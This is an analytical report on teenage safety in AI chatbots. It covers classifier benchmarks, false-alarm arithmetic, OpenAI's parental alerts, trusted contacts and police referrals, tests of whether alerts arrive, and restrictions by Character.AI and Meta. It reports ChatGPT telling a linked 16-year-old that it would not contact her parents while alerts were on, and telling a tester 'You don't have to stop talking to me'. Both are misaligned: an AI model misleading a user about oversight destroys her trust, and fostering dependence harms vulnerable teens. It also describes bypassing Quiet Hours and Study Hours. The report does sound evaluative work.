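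The gap does not look decisive when we include a baseline that flags every exchange. We calculated the false-alarm rates below from the published precision and recall.

| Tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.7% | 0.09 |
| WildGuard | 44% | 10% | 0.59 |
| Aegis | 66% | 23% | 0.74 |
| YouthSafe | 89% | 21% | 0.88 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.78 |

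Flagging every exchange gets a higher F1 score than all the existing tools because 63% of the test exchanges were risky. On such a test, F1 is higher for tools that flag often, and the Moderation API's threshold makes it flag rarely. The gap is smaller when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds. On that measure, the Moderation API scored 0.77, Aegis 0.86 and YouthSafe 0.94, while random guessing would score about 0.63.

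YouthSafe also had an advantage because it was trained on YAIR's definitions and examples, whereas the other tools were built to find different things, mostly explicit abuse, sex and violence. Some of YAIR's labels are also debatable. In one exchange labeled as undue influence, a teenager hopes to marry a girl he likes, and the chatbot says it wouldn't be surprised if he did. A general filter should allow this exchange.

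(The paper's counts of real and synthetic training examples can't both be right if the test data was kept separate. But the total is exactly what a clean split would give, so this is probably a misprint.)

Aegis is the fairest comparison because the researchers gave it YAIR's definitions and trained it further to make YouthSafe. YouthSafe caught 89% of the risky exchanges, compared with 66% for Aegis, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. In the category that includes self-harm and grooming, YouthSafe missed 12% and Aegis missed 25%. Training on young people's conversations seems to help considerably, though the gap between 0.88 and 0.09 exaggerates how much. A test on new conversations, labelled by other people, is needed to show how much of the gain would hold for other conversations.

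Like the older tools, YouthSafe scored each exchange without the dialogue before it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss dangers that develop over several turns. YouthSafe also mistook some roleplay with film villains for real violence.

### Newer classifiers and policies for young people

Developers of smaller apps often lack the expertise to define what is unsafe for a teenager. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers them ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free classifier that OpenAI released earlier. The classifier reads a written policy and the content to be judged, then gives a verdict and its reasoning, so developers can change a rule by editing the policy instead of training a new model. This approach is slow, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where the quality of the answer matters more than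 speed.

The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. This first release has no separate policy for suicide and self-harm, so a developer who relied on it alone could miss the most urgent danger. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says explicitly that they do not guarantee teenagers' safety.

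For younger children, Arif and colleagues trained a small classifier, KIDGuardLlama, to reproduce the safety scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives to chatbot replies. It gave the same score 80% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time. A small classifier needs little enough computing power to check every reply. But these figures measure agreement with another model, so KIDGuardLlama could copy the larger model's mistakes and still score well.

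### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that does very well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms, because few users are in serious danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower.

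At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of a million weekly users are at risk. A monitor with 95% recall catches 1,425 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms are real.

| Monitor | Real alarms | False alarms | People missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false-alarm rate | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12% |
| 95% recall, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1,425 | 999 | 75 | 59% |
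| 1% false-alarm rate, then a second check | 1,354 | 999 | 146 | 58% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% raises precision to 59%, but a company usually can't do that by moving the threshold without losing recall. A second check is more practical. The last row assumes one that confirms 95% of the real alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. Precision rises almost as much, but the number of people missed nearly doubles. Ash and the monitor tested by Areias and colleagues both use a quick classifier followed by a slower model.

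Precision depends heavily on how common the danger is. If 0.5% of teenagers were at risk, a figure chosen only for illustration, the monitor in the first row would have a precision of about 32%. OpenAI's estimate is also uncertain because the company has to detect these conversations before it can count them. It warns that small changes in measurement can shift the numbers a lot.

For the same reason, precision from a test full of dangerous conversations doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. The monitor in the study by Areias and colleagues had a precision of 92%, but two-thirds of its test conversations were unsafe. With the same recall and its 15% false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real among users like ChatGPT's. (The actual figure would probably be better, because even the safe conversations in that test involved mental health and were easier to mistake for a crisis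 than algebra homework.)

In the audit of Ash, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the auditing model's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, for a precision of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. With so few cases, its true recall could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Dangerous conversations were also nearly seven times as common as in OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. At that lower frequency, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 15%, even with perfect recall.

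Checking each message separately makes false alarms even more common. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently each time, someone who sends 50 a week has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm that week. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If the same monitor caught 95% of those messages, only about one in 22 of its alarms would be real.

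How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. At 12% precision, about seven people see a helpline banner they don't need for each person who might need it, which does them little harm. Sending parents needless messages about their child's suicide risk at the same rate would be much harder to justify.

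## Who is told when a teenager is in danger, and does the alert arrive?

Suppose a monitor correctly flags the late-night message from the 15-year-old who wrote that nobody would notice if she weren't around. The flag helps her only if it leads to escalation, which means referring her case to a stronger model, a human reviewer, a parent, a trusted contact or an emergency service. ChatGPT's ways of involving another person differ in who decides to do so, how long the decision takes and how much that person learns.

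| Route | Who decides | How fast | What the other person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline number in the chat | The model or the software around it, then the teenager | Immediately | Nothing, unless she makes contact |
| Alert to a linked parent | Automated systems, then usually human reviewers | Target of one hour | The type of concern, but not the chat |
| Alert to a trusted contact (adults only) | Automated systems, then human reviewers | Target of one hour | That suicide came up, but not the chat |
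| Police, for threats to others | Automated systems, then human reviewers | Depends on the case | In one case, two months of the user's messages |
| Emergency services, for self-harm | Not specified on OpenAI's parental-controls page | Not specified | Only what responders need |

Referral to a crisis hotline is the fastest and most private route to help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, in Britain to Samaritans, and elsewhere to an international directory. Nobody else finds out unless the teenager calls, but this leaves the decision to someone who may be in no state to make it.

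OpenAI disputes the finding that ChatGPT named hotlines less often after the teenage mode launched. The company says its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both claims could be true, because the Youth AI Safety Institute compared replies to the same test prompts, whereas OpenAI's data comes from real use. Displays could have increased because more teenagers wrote about suicide, or because the software showed a help panel next to replies that named no hotline.

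### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that automated systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what they find. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. The company accepted that some alerts would be false because it thought a needless alert was better than silence. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not specified who the reviewers were.

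The alerts now cover more than self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI added alerts for when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update in *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of its launch announcement. OpenAI doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, it announced alerts about eating disorders, but the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that they didn't go live until more than three weeks later, on 10 September.

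A parent learns little from an alert. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert may briefly describe the type of concern and include some sources of support, but it never includes the conversation. OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript either. Parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and each teenager can link to only one parent. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

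Human reviewers can filter out jokes, song lyrics and fiction, but reading takes time. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users of all ages show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the rate is the same among its roughly 100 million weekly teenage users, that is 150,000 teenagers a week. A monitor with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 242,000. Reviewing those flags at five minutes each would take about 20,000 hours, or the working week of 500 people. The workload for parental alerts should be much smaller, because only linked accounts can produce them. But a small team still probably can't review every plausible case, so the monitor's threshold has to be high enough to keep many of them from reaching the reviewers.

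### A contact the user chooses

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver to be alerted if they seem at serious risk of self-harm. The nominee has a week to accept. If automated systems later detect such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send a brief notice, and aim to do so in under an hour.

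According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adults always get a warning before a chat goes to reviewers for a possible alert. The help page on parental controls describes no such warning for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute recorded ChatGPT telling the user of a linked 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although notifications were on. This may be literally true of the model that writes the replies, since other software and human reviewers handle the alerts, but a teenager would reasonably take it to mean that no part of ChatGPT would alert their parents.

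OpenAI doesn't let under-18s nominate a trusted contact. In August 2025, it said it was exploring a way for teenagers to choose an emergency contact with parental oversight, but its help page now directs them to parental controls. A 17-year-old who would rather confide in an aunt than in either parent therefore has less control over who finds out than an 18-year-old.

### When OpenAI tells the police

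Under OpenAI's August 2025 policy, reviewers read conversations in which users appeared to be planning to hurt others. The reviewers could ban accounts, and if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI could refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

This policy came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for this. (The attacker may still have been 17 when OpenAI banned the account.)

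O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so they only banned the account. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leadership decided against it. Edelson, the law firm representing the Raines, is relaying other people's reporting.

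OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. Someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the timing, so reviewers can now refer a case in which some of these are missing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it were discovered today. In her letter, she dated the change to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun it before the shooting. OpenAI's commitments since the shooting include a direct point of contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

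Looser criteria should catch more real threats, but they will also send police to some people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also talk about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That concern is fair, and it applies at least as much to a suicidal teenager as to an angry one.

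IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old Florida man who had told ChatGPT he planned to kill his former girlfriend. He had begun writing about their break-up in March 2026. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which was still far more detail than a parent would get from an alert. Officers checked that the woman was safe and arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty to three charges. The summary doesn't give the date of OpenAI's report to the FBI, so we can't tell how quickly the company acted.

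*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about two a day for a service with more than a billion weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders can't judge whether 200 is too few or too many without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered, how many involved teenagers and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

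At the end of October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seemed fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, the company may pause the account. According to Constantin, OpenAI was still working on alerts to tell parents about these pauses.

It is less clear what happens when a teenager's own life is in immediate danger. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it couldn't reach a parent. On its current help page, OpenAI doesn't mention contacting them and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. If the girl's mother is asleep with her phone on silent, OpenAI makes no commitment on that page to contact anyone else.

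### Testing whether alerts arrive

The most detailed outside evidence on these alerts comes from two tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment. In the first, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts that listed a teenager's age and had no chat history, and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four characters: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. They used separate accounts to run each character for less than 5 minutes, for 15 minutes, for 30 and for 45, and also ran two of the characters for an hour.

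Every conversation included explicit disclosures within the first few exchanges. The suicidal girl, for example, asked for a plan to end her life. None of the accounts produced an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

The other test lasted weeks. The testers sent their standard crisis prompts from two linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one before the teenage mode launched and one after.

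| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists marked as warranting a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Time to alert | 3 hours and 3 days | Both within the hour |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one of the later two concerned disordered eating. The delays before the launch are measured from the first crisis-level disclosure, while "within the hour" refers to the testing on each topic, so the figures may not be exactly comparable. Still, the alerts clearly arrived faster after the launch, at least on the one account tested.

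ChatGPT sent two alerts for 251 serious prompts. A parent doesn't need an alert for every prompt, and one timely alert can be enough to start a conversation at home, so this result shouldn't be read as a failure rate of more than 99%. It is more worrying that ChatGPT sent no further alerts when the testers kept discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A mother who had checked on her daughter in August and found her well would not have learned that the danger had returned in September.

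The alerts sent after the launch also didn't include the time of the conversation. An earlier alert had arrived three days late, so a parent couldn't tell from the message whether the danger was minutes or days old. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing more about what the teenager wrote.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) also found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents were inconsistent. The researchers had a language model write risky prompts in seven categories and refine them automatically. People then entered the prompts in ChatGPT through a child's account, while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm produced alerts most often, though not every time, and prompts about pornography and health sometimes did. None of the prompts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or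 malware produced an alert.

Ersoz and colleagues treat the four categories that produced no alerts as gaps, but OpenAI designed the alerts for self-harm and hadn't promised to tell parents about fraud or malware, so the lack of alerts there may only mean that the system was working as intended. The intermittent alerts for physical harm are more relevant and fit the Institute's results. However, the researchers don't state how many sessions they ran, and a prompt about physical harm isn't necessarily a disclosure of self-harm. They also acknowledge that a missing alert could come from a policy choice, a classifier's threshold or a problem with email delivery.

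### Does OpenAI's objection explain the silence?

OpenAI argues that the Institute tested many accounts too early for alerts to work. A parent's and a teenager's accounts must first be linked for about three hours, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes a company statement that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before then. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft.

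The Institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but doesn't say how many accounts were in each group. Only the accounts linked for longer can show whether a working alert system misses explicit disclosures. If there were six of them, a system that caught 39% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of missing all six. If there were twelve, a system that caught 22% would have the same chance of missing all twelve. The results are therefore good evidence that the alerts are unreliable, but they leave the miss rate very uncertain.

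Eating-disorder alerts went live only on 10 September, so any earlier conversations with the two eating-disorder characters couldn't have triggered one. The Institute doesn't date all of these conversations, though it published a screenshot dated 17 September from a 16-year-old's free, linked account.

OpenAI's objection also reveals a weakness in the product, because the alerts won't cover the first few hours after accounts are linked. Parents may link accounts because they became worried that same day. No alerts came later from the test accounts either, so OpenAI apparently doesn't go back and check what a teenager wrote before the link became active. The objection doesn't apply to the longer test, which produced the three-day delay.

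The Institute also infers that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, not on how serious any one disclosure is. If this is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts fail to arrive, because the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer and sent many more prompts than those that produced none. The accounts in the earlier round were paid, as were those behind the later alerts that the Institute published, while all the accounts that produced no alerts were free.

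The number of prompts alone might explain the difference. The longer test produced four alerts from 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, or about one for every 200. If a dozen new accounts had each sent 20 such prompts, the same rate would give an average of 1.2 alerts and a 30% chance of none. The comparison is crude because the new accounts' disclosures were probably more explicit than most of the 792 prompts. Still, it wouldn't be very surprising for the new accounts to produce no alerts, even if history made no difference.

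The dates don't fit the Institute's explanation well either. It says both later alerts came from accounts that had been tested for weeks, but it dates the suicide and self-harm alert to 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. Unless the testers had used the account before then, it had only a few days of history. The eating-disorder alert is dated 11 September, the day after alerts of that kind went live. Both alerts came soon after testing on the topic they described, which suggests that alerts depend a good deal on what a teenager has just written.

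An alert system could still reasonably consider an account's history. A monitor that adds up weak signals, as several researchers recommend, will respond more readily to an account with many of them. That helps with a teenager who only hints at trouble, but an explicit request for help with suicide should be enough by itself to trigger an alert. The Institute may be right about the homework user, but it didn't test such an account. Researchers could do so by sending the same disclosure from accounts of the same age and type, all linked for weeks, half with a history of homework and half with a history of distress.

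Alerts also depend on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. OpenAI told Axios that age prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added content protections in the meantime. This could explain why ChatGPT never moved an account into the teenage mode during the Institute's week-long age test. But Fried reports that the interim protections are weaker than those of the teenage mode, and she doesn't mention parental alerts among them.

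### A phone call within 15 minutes

Apps built for teenagers' mental health can respond much faster. When the Youth AI Safety Institute separately evaluated such apps, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is also more likely than an email to wake someone at night, and the caller can explain what to do next.

This shows that a fast alert is technically possible, but not how accurate these apps are. An app that phoned a parent after every mention of death would pass the same test. The Institute's comparison doesn't include the number of apps or disclosures tested, the share of calls that were false alarms, or what happened to any real families who got a call.

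OpenAI also has a harder job, because ChatGPT serves far more people and most of its conversations have nothing to do with mental health. On an app for distressed teenagers, a larger share of alarms should be real, and the company can expect to spend more on each user. The Institute accepts that some difference in approach is reasonable. But OpenAI could reserve phone calls for cases its reviewers have confirmed, and ask for a parent's number when the accounts are linked. That would require more staff, but far fewer than phoning about every automated flag.

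### When telling a parent could do harm

The Institute's suicidal character, a 14-year-old called Amara, lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. She tells ChatGPT that her father will kill her if it contacts him. The Institute counts the missing alert as a failure, but an alert could have put her in more danger. Leaving the transcript out of the alert would help only a little, since her father would still learn that she had discussed suicide.

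Alerts are still worth keeping despite families like hers, because many parents would want to help and could do so quickly. OpenAI's system gives teenagers some protection, because they must agree to link their account to a parent's and can unlink it. But a controlling father could insist on the link, and he would be notified if she ended it. It would be safer if reviewers checked whether the teenager had described abuse at home and, if so, sent the alert elsewhere. OpenAI's help page describes no alternative recipient. Letting teenagers nominate another adult would help, as long as an abusive parent couldn't veto the choice.

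Alerts could also discourage teenagers from confiding in a chatbot. If half of those in danger stopped mentioning it, even a system that caught every disclosure would reach only the other half. Some might switch to a chatbot without alerts, or tell nobody. Tech Policy Press asks how companies can make such controls feel supportive rather than alienating, and questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict.

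Being honest about the alerts may be part of the answer. A teenager who has read that ChatGPT won't contact her parents, and then finds that OpenAI has emailed her mother, has good reason not to trust it again. OpenAI could warn teenagers before it sends an alert, as it does with adults, and offer to help them tell their parents themselves first. A teenager might unlink the accounts when she saw the warning, so OpenAI would have to send an alert already under review even if she did. It might have to skip the warning for someone in immediate danger.

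Many parents will never get an alert because they haven't linked their accounts. The Institute recommends making links compulsory or providing another route to help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of teenagers have linked accounts, the monitor catches 90% of real crises, and reviewers confirm 90% of those. Alerts would go out for about 24% of teenagers in crisis. Perfect detection and review would raise this only to 30%, while linking every account would raise it to 81%. The actual figure could be lower than such averages suggest, because teenagers who get on badly with their parents are probably less likely to accept a link. But a compulsory link could drive those teenagers to lie about their age or use another chatbot, and it could endanger someone like Amara.

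Parents who get too many false alerts may start to ignore them. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of users each week, independently, and every flag went straight to a parent, about 41% of parents would get at least one false alert in a year. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false flags, that share would fall to about 5%. Human review is therefore worth some delay, though not three days. At the rate the Institute observed, parents ignoring alerts is a much smaller worry than parents not getting them, so OpenAI could repeat an alert when a serious risk continues.

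The Institute's tests and the study by Ersoz and colleagues measured whether an alert arrived, not whether it made a teenager safer. OpenAI bases its trusted-contact feature on expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide, which is a good reason to think that telling a caring adult could help. But an automated message from a technology company differs from ordinary support, and its effect depends on how the adult responds. A frightened parent might take the phone away and start an argument, or stay with the teenager and call a doctor.

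Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes by counting alerts. They would need to follow families afterwards and ask whether the teenager got care, whether she felt safer, and whether she would confide in anyone again. Withholding alerts from a comparison group would be hard to justify, but OpenAI could randomly vary details such as whether parents get a phone call or an email, and how much advice comes with it. Such a study could show which kind of alert helps most, but not how much better any alert is than none.

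## Does restricting teenagers' access work better?

The safeguards described so far depend on recognising danger in what a teenager or a chatbot writes. A company can rely less on that by removing a feature, closing the app at night, interrupting long sessions or keeping teenagers out altogether. These limits can also help when a teenager spends so much time with a chatbot that sleep, schoolwork and friendships suffer, a harm that no check on single replies would catch.

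When Character.AI restricted teenagers' access in October 2025, it cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If the harm comes from the relationship with a character, better refusals won't remove it.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit as the deadline approached. The company also promised a new system for checking ages. It was facing several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was also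 examining how chatbots from Character.AI and six other companies affected children.

Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. TechPlugged's *Character.ai launches Stories as it limits open ended chat* describes Stories as a more structured feature meant to keep younger users engaged. SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, or about two million people, to leave. That estimate is probably too high, since these users lost the chat but kept their accounts.

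The ban could work only if Character.AI knew which users were under 18. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes only one age check, a typed date of birth. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, calls the enforcement weak and reports anecdotally that young people still got in. But both sources refer to the ban as upcoming, so they may not describe the system the company promised.

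There is even less evidence about what happened to the teenagers. A fall in under-18 chats on Character.AI would not show that teenagers were safer, because they could have moved to another app or registered again as adults. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across several apps, before and after the ban, and measure things like sleep, distress and time with friends. No such study appears in the accounts of the ban.

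Character.AI may not survive. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. That explanation doesn't show how much the loss of teenage chat contributed. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer came forward. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a lasting licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The technology could therefore outlive the company, and a rule that Character.AI adopted voluntarily would not automatically bind anyone else who used the technology.

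### Meta removes the characters and keeps the assistant

Meta offers AI characters and a general assistant, Meta AI, and has restricted them differently. In 2025, Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents block individual characters or switch off all one-on-one character chats. Fortune (2025) reports that parents would get a summary of topics but not the chats themselves, and that they could not switch off the assistant.

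Before those controls arrived, Meta said in January 2026 that it would stop teenagers from using any of its characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered teenage accounts and people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta gave no date for the new characters, which would be limited to subjects such as sport and education. The announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over allegations that Meta's platform had exposed children to sexual exploitation.

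That case later led to further changes. TechRepublic reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those for AI chatbots. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) instead says Meta agreed to the changes.

Removing the characters makes sense if the main danger is attachment or romantic roleplay. It does much less about dangerous information or missed crises, because teenagers kept access to the assistant, Meta AI, which had done badly in the 2025 tests on hints of violence and warning signs of mental illness. Meta may have improved it since, but pausing the characters would not have fixed either failure.

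Teenagers can also become attached to a general assistant. When testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it accepted the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It wrote the same sentence before and after its teenage mode launched. A company that bans characters but leaves this behaviour in its assistant has removed only the most obvious form of the problem.

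### Quiet Hours and break reminders

Limits on time are milder than a ban, and ChatGPT has several. The Institute tested them in 2026 with these results.

| Control | Intended effect | Result in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Hours | Close the app at times a linked parent chooses | Worked until the tester changed a device setting |
| Study Hours | Start new chats in a tutoring mode at set times | A small edit to the first message turned tutoring off for that chat |
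| Homework reminder | Steer the teenager towards tutoring | Appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 |
| Break reminder | Encourage a pause in long use | Appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts |

Quiet Hours came closest to a real limit. While it was on, the app shut down and the teenager couldn't open a chat, so the model's training made no difference. Its weakness was that the software relied on the device's clock. OpenAI could fix that by enforcing the parent's schedule on its own servers, though the schedule would still cover only accounts linked to a parent's.

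Break reminders have a different flaw. They seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a teenager spends on ChatGPT. The two reminders testers saw appeared in conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing one.

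(A long single chat is also where safety training can weaken, so a reminder there has some value. But two examples are too few to establish what triggers one.)

ChatGPT did interrupt teenagers for other reasons. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate the app. During an escalating conversation about psychosis, it asked which of two replies the tester preferred. OpenAI can evidently interrupt a long conversation, so break reminders seem to be rare because of when it chooses to show them rather than because of a technical limit.

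Even a reliable reminder might not achieve much. The homework reminder appeared almost every time, but ChatGPT still did the work in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. A teenager can dismiss a suggestion to take a break as easily as a homework reminder. The Institute counted reminders but did not measure whether they led real teenagers to stop. A reminder could also do harm if it interrupted a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and ended the conversation before the chatbot had named anyone who could help.

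### The call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT

After these tests, the Institute asked OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access to ChatGPT until independent testing shows that OpenAI's announced safety features work as intended. It also wants OpenAI to treat every user as under 18 unless verified as an adult. Chatterjee (2026) covered the recommendation for NPR, the American public radio network, in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*.

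The Institute's demand is more achievable than it sounds, because it doesn't require proof that every reply will be safe. While real teenagers were kept out, independent testers could use test accounts to check whether alerts arrive within an hour, whether Quiet Hours works and whether ChatGPT meets the Institute's 95% standard for crisis referrals. The demand also puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which has the data and decides when to launch. OpenAI announced new features on 18 August but released some of them more than four weeks later, so a parent who trusted the announcement would have relied on protection that didn't yet exist.

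The Institute weakens its recommendation by comparing ChatGPT with a standard rather than with what teenagers would do without it. Closing ChatGPT to teenagers would end the missed referrals, but it would also remove everyday advice that the Institute found generally suitable.

Many young people use chatbots for help they may not seek elsewhere. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens' mental health*, cites a study in JAMA Pediatrics in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 63.3% of those, or about 12% of the whole age group, had told no one. This can be used to argue against a ban, since it suggests that many people would lose a private source of advice, or for one, since it also suggests that nobody would notice if the advice were bad.

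In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans and age verification. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers both to be ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. It prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But several of ChatGPT's parental controls failed in the 2026 tests, so these alternatives to a ban need the same evidence that the Institute is asking for.

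### What teenagers lose, and where they go

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, is the best account of how young people experience these restrictions. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used a language model to pick out those that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of those it labelled as a teenager's, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. The final analysis covered 3,930 posts. The researchers could not verify anyone's age, and people who post about AI companions are probably more attached to them than most users.

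Some of these users accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health but lost access because they were a minor. Another was put in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, and left the platform because they feared being hacked or identified. Users also wanted time to adjust and something to replace what they lost.

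The same posts contain some of the strongest evidence for restriction. One user had been giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another described characters that acted upset when told the user would be away. A user had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable, which shows how harmful dependence can be and how risky it could be to remove access overnight. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed the company's own ban as a first step but raised the same concern about removing access suddenly. Character.AI gave users just under four weeks' notice.

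China introduced a much broader restriction in July 2026, when it banned emotional AI relationships involving minors, according to *Falling in love with a chatbot is now off limits for kids* (Mehrotra, 2026). The policy also covers services that lead to emotional dependence. Some users described an "emotional void" afterwards, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites a Chinese news report that three large chatbots, Doubao, Qianwen and Yuanbao, withdrew their custom agents shortly before the rules took effect. The users' reactions don't come specifically from teenagers, and grief at losing a companion doesn't show whether people were better or worse off a year later.

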